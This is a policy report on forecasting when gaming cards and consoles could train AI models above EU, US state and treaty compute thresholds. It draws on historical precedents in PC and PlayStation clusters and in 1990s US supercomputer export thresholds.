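# Forecasting when consumer hardware becomes unmonitored AI training compute

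## What is being forecast, and the rules at stake

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. The European Union and some US states attach duties to AI models according to how much computation developers used to train them, and US export rules restrict the chips that do such computation fastest. Both approaches rely on developers training the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can count and inspect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that also relies on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that checking compliance is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them.

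PCs, games consoles and gaming graphics cards contain chips that do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, but shops sell them by the million and no regulator keeps a list of their owners. They are unmonitored compute, meaning computing power that no regulator registers or observes, whether or not anyone is hiding it. The forecast is of when such hardware could support training runs large enough for the rules to matter. Scher and colleagues themselves count the spread of hardware among the developments that could make a treaty impossible to verify, and think this becomes more likely the longer governments wait.

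### Training compute and chip speed

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while running large amounts of data through it. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute, as Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it, is the total number of operations the process requires. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

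training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

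FLOP measures an amount of computing work, and FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

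That figure assumes the chip never pauses. In a real run, it waits for data from its memory and for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run uses. Large data-centre runs commonly reach around 40 per cent, which would cut the A100's total for the week to about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Utilisation matters a good deal for consumer hardware because slow connections lower it.

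Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The number format matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, training the 70-billion-parameter model above would take about 500 years on one H100, or three months on 2,000 of them.

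### Gaming cards and data-centre chips

Nvidia designs both graphics cards for games and chips for AI data centres, often from the same generation of technology, and the same programming tools run on both. They differ mostly in the components around their arithmetic units.

| | RTX 5090 (gaming card) | H100 SXM (data-centre chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed in the usual training mode | about 210 trillion FLOP/s | about 990 trillion FLOP/s |
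| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Connection to neighbouring chips | PCIe slot, about 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |

About five gaming cards match one H100 in arithmetic speed, but memory is a harder limit. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s and leave no working space for the run.

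Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. Inside a server, H100s do this over Nvidia's NVLink connection, which is about seven times as fast as the gaming card's slot. Cards in different homes are connected only by broadband, which is thousands of times slower than NVLink. Researchers have developed low-communication training methods, which let distant machines exchange far less data than ordinary training requires. How well these methods work on large models is among the main uncertainties in any forecast.

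Nvidia also restricts its customers' use of gaming cards by contract. The licence for the GeForce driver, the software that operates the cards, forbids deployment in data centres, except for blockchain work. This can deter a cloud provider that wants to protect its reputation and its supply relationship with Nvidia. It does not restrict someone with a few cards at home, and it gives governments no information about who owns the cards.

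### Use, scale and visibility

"AI training on consumer hardware" can mean three different events. One is simply that people use such hardware for AI. They have done so for well over a decade, and hobbyists and students now routinely adapt small models on gaming PCs. None of the rules below concerns this kind of use.

Training a model above a legal threshold is a much larger undertaking. At 40 per cent utilisation, one RTX 5090 would take about 3,800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. To finish in three months, somebody would have to keep about 15,000 cards busy and solve the memory and communication problems. Each threshold has its own crossing date, which is the date when training on consumer hardware is forecast to reach it.

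A regulator cannot tell from a crossing date alone when it will lose sight of large training runs. Fifteen thousand RTX 5090s in one warehouse would draw more than eight megawatts, which an electricity company could hardly overlook, while the same cards in 15,000 homes would look like 15,000 people playing games. But the organisers of a scattered run may announce it and recruit volunteers in public, and the organisers of a secret run may use data-centre chips that no authority has located, rather than consumer hardware.

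Repurposing means using hardware in quantity for serious computing that its maker did not sell it for. It has happened repeatedly since the 1990s, and these past cases bear on both dates. The repurposing lag is the time from a device's arrival on the market to either its first serious use or its use at scale for another purpose. These two milestones can be years apart, so a lag means little unless we know which one it refers to.

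### Thresholds that bind the developer

Training thresholds and export rules can both leave consumer hardware unmonitored, but for different reasons. A training threshold applies to the developer and the training run. Someone who uses 10^25 FLOP on gaming PCs must notify the European Commission just as they would if they had used a data centre, so the law fails only when nobody notices the run. An export rule covers chips with certain listed properties. A chip that lacks them can be exported lawfully, so the rule can fail even when the officials who enforce it see the shipment.

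The EU AI Act sets the threshold with the widest reach. It regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that place it in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission may also change the threshold, and Article 51 lists increased hardware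 efficiency as one reason for doing so.

The EU also has a lower threshold, which gets less attention. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes July 2025 guidelines in which the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Consumer hardware would reach this threshold long before the higher one, but the duties at this level are mostly about documentation.

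In the United States, state law sets the thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. A loose group that managed to train a model with more than 10^26 operations on its members' PCs would be a frontier developer but almost certainly not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework.

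New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered developers based on their compute spending. Amendments aligned it with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Both states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government of training above that threshold, report how they protected the finished model and share the results of safety tests. Heim and Koessler point out that it also had a separate reporting duty for computing clusters, which depended on speed and applied whether or not the owner trained anything. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. The duty covered only machines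 in a single data centre with fast networking between them, so it excluded computers in people's homes, however many there were.

These laws differ in what training compute they count. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, arguing that later training usually adds about 1 per cent and is often done by other companies. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because developers now use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning after the initial run. The choice matters for consumer hardware because some kinds of later training need less communication between machines than pre-training does.

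The thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart, and the work they represent increases accordingly. The lowest and third figures below come from the treaty proposal, which has no legal force.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Work for one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty proposal: approval and monitoring | 0.8 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU sign of a general-purpose model; treaty proposal's ban on further training of existing models | 8 years |
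| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty proposal: ban | 80 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 800 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, repealed US order | 8,000 years |

### Export rules that define the chip

US export controls approach the same technology through its hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes them, rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

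TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. The formula therefore amounts to multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which for an H100 gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. If a chip handles several number formats, exporters use the highest result. They must leave out the extra speed that chips gain by skipping zeros, although manufacturers often advertise it.

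TPP overstates how fast gaming cards are at training compared with an H100. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, which is 42 per cent of an H100's, but it has only 21 per cent of an H100's speed in the mode that training normally uses. In that mode the chip keeps its running sums in 32-bit format, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half rate, and TPP is based on the full rate.

The bureau first controlled these chips in October 2022, under a category called 3A090, which covered only chips that were fast and also had very fast connections to other chips. A gaming card without such connections was not covered, however fast it was. The Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with two simpler paragraphs. The stricter one covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more that also has high performance per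 square millimetre of silicon.

A note to 3A090 exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for use in data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which scores about 3,600, is exempt as a gaming card, but it is dense enough that the same silicon in a data-centre product would fall under the stricter paragraph. The RTX 5090 scores over 4,800 and stays in the category, although the 2023 rule let exporters of gaming chips with scores that high notify the bureau instead of applying for a full licence. Chips outside 3A090 can still be controlled. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, most graphics processors fall under either 3A090 or a milder category, 3A991, which has different licensing requirements.

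The exemption thus depends on what the maker intended and how it advertised the product. How a buyer later uses the card does not affect its classification. This gap began to matter in practice when Chinese firms started putting gaming cards into servers.

The bureau has made the phrase stricter for factories and packaging firms. Since the due diligence rules in Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), they must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strict paragraph and is for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It applies to chips from designers that the bureau has not approved or authorised. It is aimed at firms that pass off an AI chip as something else, and does not affect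 a gaming card from an approved designer.

The same November rule also controls how chips are used. The stated aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre supplying such companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Sites that work together over a network count as one data centre. The requirement covers only chips in 3A090 and a few related categories, so it does not apply to an RTX 5080 either.

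The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers memory bandwidth as well as speed for direct chip sales to China. Its January rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The RTX 5090 is far below both figures.

### The treaty proposal

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft combines the two approaches by limiting the size of training runs and requiring owners to register hardware. It would ban training with more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models with more than 10^23. Developers would need inspectors' approval before starting runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban's thresholds. To stop developers from lowering their count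 by using numbers with fewer bits, the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Registration begins at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident and a banned run on unregistered hardware would be impractically slow. A single cluster of 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so at that limit the agreement relies on developers asking for approval.

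The draft has no exemption for consumer hardware like the American one. Its definition of AI chips may extend to hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" that people can repurpose. The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and instead applies its limit to the capacity of the whole cluster. Measured by TPP, 37 RTX 5090s would stay just under the limit, and a 38th would put the owner on the register.

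The difficulty is then in deciding what counts as a cluster. Chips belong to one if they share a site, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. The last condition covers gaming PCs that jointly train a model over home broadband, but an inspector who finds one of those PCs sees only a machine below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledged this weakness and added a second limit to the definition, 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s contain. The new limit matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. It makes little difference for gaming cards, because it takes forty RTX 5090s to reach 1,280 GB, and that many already exceed the original limit on speed.

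## PCs and game consoles built into supercomputers, 1994 to 2010

Scientists were joining ordinary PCs into larger computers three decades before anyone drafted a treaty that counted such groups as clusters. In the early 1990s a supercomputer cost millions of dollars, and many people had to share it. The Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*, the abstract of a 2000 talk, gives the example of the Cray C-90, which could perform 16 billion FLOP/s. Most of its users ran their programs on a single processor, at 1 billion FLOP/s.

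### The Beowulf clusters

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a $50,000 computer that could perform a billion FLOP/s and be used by a single scientist (Cohen, 1999, *Computing with Beowulf*). Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, who worked at a research centre there, began the Beowulf project in early 1994 to find out whether a group of PCs could meet this goal. Their first machine connected 16 PCs with 100 MHz Intel 486 processors over Ethernet, the standard office network, which then carried 10 megabits per second. It cost about $40,000, according to the team's 1995 paper, as quoted in *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader, 2026). On real programs, the machine performed about 50 million FLOP/s, a twentieth of the goal.

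Even these modest processors were too fast for the network. According to Merkey's *Beowulf History*, switches that would have given each PC its own connection were still expensive, so Becker rewrote the network drivers to spread each PC's traffic over two or more Ethernets. He could do this because the PCs ran Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone may change. Linux also had no per-machine licence fee, which Ridge, Becker and colleagues list among its advantages in *Beowulf*.

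Message-passing libraries, chiefly PVM and MPI, are standard sets of commands that programs on separate computers use to exchange data. Earlier builders of parallel machines had relied on special connecting chips and their own ways of programming, and the software usually became useless when the machine did. A program written with MPI would also run on the next cluster, whoever made its processors or network, so builders could use each new generation of PCs without rewriting their programs. That was valuable because PC processors had more than doubled in speed every year for four years when Ridge and colleagues wrote in 1997.

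The project met its goal in 1996 with clusters that used a new processor, the 200 MHz Pentium Pro, and a new network, Fast Ethernet, which carried 100 megabits per second. Los Alamos National Laboratory built one named Loki and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built one named Hyglac, each from 16 PCs. Hill's *I'm Not Going to Pay a Lot for This Supercomputer!* puts the list price of the parts at about $51,000 for Loki and $48,500 for Hyglac. Connected at a conference that November, the two clusters ran a simulation of bodies attracting each other by gravity at 2.19 billion FLOP/s. Per processor, that was more than twice as fast as a Cray T3D and nearly as fast as an IBM SP-2.

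Loki then ran a ten-day simulation of galaxy formation with 9.75 million particles, averaging 879 million FLOP/s. Hill stresses that the team tuned this run for its scientific results and not for speed, so it is a reasonable marker of first serious use. The run came two to three years after the project began, but only about a year after Intel released the Pentium Pro in November 1995. Warren, Becker and colleagues reported that an equivalent cluster would have cost less than $30,000 by August 1997.

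The Los Alamos group's next machine, Avalon, was large enough to compete with commercial supercomputers. In *Avalon*, Warren, Hagberg and colleagues report that the first 70 computers arrived on 10 April 1998 and were working together three days later, after 28 hours of labour. The group doubled the cluster to 140 machines in September, bringing its total cost to $313,000. The same amount of computing on the laboratory's central machines would have cost at least $45,000 a week, so Avalon paid for itself in about seven weeks. Four people maintained it in their spare time.

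Avalon used PC boards, memory and disks, but its Alpha processors came from the workstation market and few households owned one. It ranked 315th in June 1998 and 113th that November on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. It was the first Linux cluster to make the list, although TOP500's *University of California at Berkeley* shows that a home-made cluster of workstations had ranked 344th a year earlier.

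### Which problems suited a slow network

A cluster connected by Ethernet could match a supercomputer on one problem and fail badly on another. Suppose each of Loki's 16 PCs holds a 100 × 100 × 100-cell block of a simulated fluid, with one 8-byte number per cell. If each step takes 100 operations per cell, each PC must perform 100 million operations per step. At Loki's average of about 55 million FLOP/s per processor, this takes 1.8 seconds.

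Before the next step, the PC must send neighbouring PCs the values at the edges of its block. The six faces have 10,000 cells each, which makes 480,000 bytes at 8 bytes per cell. Fast Ethernet moved about 10 million bytes per second, so the exchange takes about 0.05 seconds, and the PC spends less than 3 per cent of its time communicating.

If every cell instead affects every other, each PC needs all the numbers from the other 15. Receiving those 120 million bytes takes 12 seconds, so the PC spends only 13 per cent of its time computing, and faster processors would barely help. Ordinary AI training resembles this second case because the machines must combine their results for every parameter at each step.

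Adding PCs can also make the first problem resemble the second. If eight times as many PCs divide up the same fluid, each has an eighth as many cells as before but a quarter as much surface, so communication takes up about twice as large a share of its time.

Most of the applications that succeeded needed little or no communication between processors. Cohen describes a Goddard cluster of 128 Pentium Pros, built for $210,000, that divided a large satellite image into regions in 1.4 hours. The same job took 1.8 hours on 512 processors of a Cray T3E. The program's author attributed the cluster's faster time to the program's very low need for communication and the PCs' larger cache memory. Another Goddard scientist gave each processor a different model of the universe to test and finished 96 models in little over a day, which would have taken three months on his workstation.

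Such comparisons overstate the PCs' advantage, as some of the project's own members acknowledged. Sterling and Savarese (1999), in *A Coming of Age for Beowulf-Class Computing*, found that tightly connected commercial machines cost 8 to 12 times as much as a Beowulf with the same number of processors and similar peak speed. But they doubted that the Beowulf would keep this advantage if buyers compared price per unit of network capacity. They also reported that Fast Ethernet made up less than a quarter of a cluster's price, while Myrinet, a specialised network with about ten times the bandwidth, made up about half.

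### From home-made clusters to commercial products

Clusters took about ten years from the start of the Beowulf project to dominate supercomputing, far longer than they took to become useful. TOP500 (2002) counted 93 clusters among the 500 fastest machines eight years after the first Beowulf. The number reached 149 in June 2003 and 208 in November, when TOP500 (2003) reported that clusters had become the most common design. Tech Monitor reported 291, or 58 per cent, for June 2004, but noted that the line between clusters and other machines was blurred.

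The Beowulf design spread widely, but by 2003 most clusters contained little that a household would buy. TOP500 counted 149 clusters on its June 2003 list, of which users had designed and assembled only 23 themselves. Companies had built the other 126, typically with server processors. TOP500's *Highlights* (2004) show that by November 2004 IBM and Hewlett-Packard supplied more than three-quarters of all the machines on the list. A government that wanted to know who had the largest clusters could have got most of the answer from those two manufacturers.

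In autumn 2003 Virginia Tech, a public university, connected 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 desktop computers to build the world's third-fastest supercomputer, which reached 10.28 trillion FLOP/s. Apple had begun shipping the G5 only that August, so the lag between the computer's release and its use in a supercomputer was about three months. The builders did not have to spend years on software because Linux-like operating systems and message-passing libraries already existed. However, they needed a specialised InfiniBand network, which no home user had. Within a year, the university had replaced the desktops with Apple's rack-mounted servers.

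Bader argues that clusters with networks such as Myrinet, not Beowulfs, became the model for modern supercomputers. He has a personal interest in this claim because he designed Roadrunner, a 1998 Linux cluster that used Myrinet. Later rankings mostly support him where the fastest machines are concerned. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2010), Gigabit Ethernet was still the most common network, with 227 systems, but only one of the 50 fastest machines used it. The 214 InfiniBand systems delivered well over twice as much total computing as the Gigabit Ethernet systems.

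Clusters also made US export rules less effective, because the rules limited sales of fast computers but could not reliably stop a buyer from connecting slower ones.

### PlayStation clusters

Game consoles offered even more arithmetic per dollar than PCs. Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000, and the Japanese government briefly treated it as a controlled export. Sony later sold a kit that let owners install Linux on the console. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois used this kit to build a cluster of about 70 consoles for roughly $50,000.

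Each console had a peak speed of about 6 billion FLOP/s, for a total of more than 400 billion. NCSA's main new cluster that year, built from Dell servers, had a peak of 15.3 trillion. The consoles were a cheap way to get about 3 per cent of a leading supercomputer's peak speed, but scientists could seldom get close to the consoles' peak because each one had only 32 megabytes of memory and programmers had to write special code for the units that did the fast arithmetic. The centre ran some chemistry and physics programs on the console cluster, which remained an experiment.

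The PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006, was much better suited to science. Sony, IBM and Toshiba had designed its Cell processor with one general-purpose core and several simple, fast ones. Linux programs could use six of the fast cores, which together performed about 150 billion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The console had a Gigabit Ethernet socket, and owners could set up Linux through a menu option called "Install Other OS" without buying a kit.

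Researchers put the PlayStation 3 to serious use within about a year of its release. By early 2007 Frank Mueller at North Carolina State University had built a cluster of eight consoles, and Gaurav Khanna at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth soon used another small cluster to simulate black holes. In 2008 an international team used about 200 consoles at a Swiss university to forge a security certificate that web browsers would have trusted, which showed that an ageing cryptographic method was unsafe.

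From March 2007, people could also donate their home consoles' spare time to Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates how proteins fold. That September, its volunteers' machines together passed a quadrillion FLOP/s, a speed no supercomputer on the TOP500 had reached. The project could use so many scattered machines because it divided its work into pieces that each machine could finish alone, so a home broadband connection to Stanford was enough.

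### Subsidised hardware and the Condor Cluster

The PlayStation 3 appealed to supercomputer builders partly because Sony initially sold it for less than it cost to make. The research firm iSuppli estimated in 2006 that the $499 model cost about $800 in parts and manufacturing. Sony expected to recover the difference from its share of game sales, so a laboratory that bought hundreds of consoles and no games got the discount without paying it back. The discount shrank as Sony's costs later fell, but a console remained far cheaper than a server with a similar processor.

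The US Air Force used this price difference on the largest scale. Its research laboratory in Rome, New York, unveiled the Condor Cluster in December 2010, four years after the PlayStation 3's release. The cluster combined about 1,760 of the consoles with 168 graphics processors and 84 coordinating servers. The laboratory reported a peak speed of 500 trillion FLOP/s and a cost of about $2 million, which it estimated was 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an equivalent conventional system. It bought the consoles for about $400 each and said that comparable computing hardware would have cost around $10,000 per unit. One H100 now performs about twice as many operations per second as the cluster, though on 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers.

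Condor's rank among the world's fastest computers depends on the number format used to measure speed. The Air Force described it as one of the 40 fastest, but the TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers, and a PlayStation 3 was roughly ten times slower on those than on 32-bit numbers. Without Condor's graphics processors, the consoles would have had difficulty reaching 31.1 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of the last machine on the November 2010 list. IBM sold a server version of the Cell processor with much faster 64-bit arithmetic, at a far higher price. Slow 64-bit arithmetic mattered less for Condor's own work, which included processing radar and satellite images and could use 32-bit numbers.

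Each console also had only 256 megabytes of main memory, and Sony's control software kept Linux programs from using the graphics chip. Condor was a poor substitute for a general-purpose supercomputer, but it was a bargain for a laboratory with suitable problems and staff who could program the Cell processor.

### Sony removes the Linux option

Sony left the Linux option out of the slimmer PlayStation 3 it released in September 2009, saying that it would have had to keep adapting the supporting software to new components. It then removed the option from older consoles with a software update on 1 April 2010, citing security. A few months earlier, the hacker George Hotz had announced a way to use Linux to get past the console's protections. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and to newer games.

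This was a small loss for existing clusters, because their consoles were not used for games. The Air Force laboratory had already bought its machines, and it unveiled Condor eight months after the update. But the laboratory told reporters that consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new software, which made them useless to the cluster. Its supply of working machines could therefore only shrink.

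Building a new cluster became harder because new consoles no longer ran Linux, and the only dependable source was old stock that had never received the update. Hackers restored Linux on some consoles within a year, but a university or government laboratory could hardly base a long-term project on a method that Sony was fighting in court. Sony's update changed what the machines could do, unlike Nvidia's licence terms for gaming cards. But Sony acted more than three years after the first clusters appeared, and the update could not reach consoles that their owners kept offline.

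By then, researchers who wanted cheap computing power could use graphics processors instead. These had become much easier to program, and Nvidia was encouraging scientists to buy them. In November 2010, three of the four fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 used Nvidia chips.

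## The United States' attempt to forecast uncontrollable computers, 1991 to 2006

The US government restricted exports of fast computers long before anyone could build one from PCs. In 1949 it and its allies began coordinating controls on technology that could help communist countries' armed forces. Computers mattered because they helped design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. By the 1980s PC makers around the world were producing millions of machines, far too many to control. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed early models such as the IBM PC-XT for export. Officials then had to set, and keep revising, the line between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

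In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to work out the speed above which computer exports should be controlled. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) forecast the speed of computers beyond the government's control for each of the next few years. This forecast is the closest precedent for predicting when consumer hardware will be beyond the reach of rules on AI.

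### Thresholds in MTOPS

From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled a list of about ten supercomputers by name. In June 1991 they replaced the list with an export threshold of 195 MTOPS. MTOPS are millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. Exporters calculated it from a machine's specifications, multiplying the speed of each processor by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it worked on:

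adjustment = 1/3 + bit length / 96

A processor that performed 300 million operations per second scored 300 MTOPS if the numbers were 64-bit and 200 if they were 32-bit. Exporters then added up the processors' scores, with a discount for each processor after the first. Officials could rate any machine quickly because nobody had to run a test program. But the score did not reflect memory size and barely reflected the connections between processors, so two computers with the same score could differ greatly in what they could do.

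The table shows the thresholds for exports to Russia, China and similar countries, which the government placed in the third of four tiers ("tier 3") from 1996. For several years the government set a lower threshold for military buyers.

| Date of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
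| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold from 1993 was 1,500 MTOPS. Some accounts give 2,000, which the Clinton administration proposed before negotiating with Japan and settling for the lower figure. The later dates are when changes were announced, and some took effect months afterwards. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains that the August 2000 changes had to go through a waiting period imposed by Congress.

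Over ten and a half years the threshold rose 974-fold, or about 92 per cent a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two defined a supercomputer for all destinations and the rest applied to one group of countries. The rise was also uneven. The civilian threshold grew by about 120 per cent a year until January 1996 and by 35 per cent a year from then until August 2000, then increased nearly sevenfold in less than a year and a half. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete in 1991, the year the series began.

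### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues started from the premise that a threshold is useful only if three conditions hold: some important military work requires very fast computers, countries of concern are capable of that work, and governments can keep the computers from them. The third condition sets a lower bound on the threshold. A threshold below that bound would cover computers that buyers could get anyway, which would burden exporters and discredit the controls.

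The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could either buy in spite of the controls or build for itself. To judge which computers had escaped control, Goodman and colleagues considered several properties:

- **Numbers sold.** A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not of tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where they would lose track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
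- **Price.** A computer that costs less than about $500,000 is within the budget of many university and company departments, so it has a much larger market.
- **Size.** Small machines are easy to move and need no special room or cooling.
- **Sales through dealers.** When a manufacturer sells in bulk to dealers, it may not know who the final users are.
- **Age.** Owners replace and resell machines, and the second-hand market is large two or three years after a product's launch.
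- **Ease of upgrading.** In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a PowerChallenge with two processors for $128,000 and one with 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine below the threshold and add processors later without the company's help.

No formula combined these properties. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that controllability is a matter of degree and depends on how much a government is willing to spend. For the most powerful uncontrollable computers of 1995, they chose machines such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, which had sold several thousand units.

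The forecast assumed that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. Machines launched in 1995 would therefore set the lower bound for 1997, so most of the forecast came from products already on sale. The lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, and the forecasters expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. They admitted that two years might be too long, because manufacturers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in that time.

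Computers built in Russia, China and India could have raised the lower bound further. India had bought an American Cray X-MP for its weather bureau in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by high prices, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param, from commercially available Western processors. By 1992 a version with 64 processors had a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP/s. By 1995, though, American commercial machines had overtaken nearly everything these countries could build, and the lower bound depended on what American companies were selling.

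### The applications worth protecting

The upper bound came from military work that still needed a computer faster than the lower bound. A threshold set above the upper bound would release machines that this work required. Goodman and colleagues therefore looked for the slowest computer on which each application was still useful, which could be far slower than the one its users had. Engineers designing the F-22 fighter, for example, used increasingly fast machines but could have done the work on much slower ones.

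This was the weaker half of the method. The researchers had about three months and a Defense Department database of roughly 700 applications, which recorded what people were using and hoped to buy, not the minimum they needed. The researchers could interview users of only a small fraction of the applications, and those users were accustomed to asking for faster machines.

One group of applications needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another needed at least about 10,000. The second group included detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defences against anti-ship missiles. A large share of the research and design work needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, a level of performance anyone could buy. The basic calculations for designing a nuclear weapon or breaking codes, the two uses that had traditionally justified the controls, also needed less than 1,000 MTOPS.

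A threshold made sense only while there was a gap between the two bounds. In 1995 the gap ran from 4,200 to about 7,000 MTOPS, and about half the computers on the TOP500 list were above the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues warned that the gap could close if the industry moved from specialized machines to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine.

The government set the tier 3 threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the recommended range. It set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000, less than half the lower bound. By the researchers' reasoning, the military threshold therefore covered machines that those buyers could obtain anyway.

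Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. According to CISAC's summary, there were many important applications, but few strongly met all three conditions.

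### The forecasts and what happened

In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that the first forecast, from the 1995 study, had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was a much easier test than checking the study's actual forecast for that date, which was about 7,500 MTOPS.

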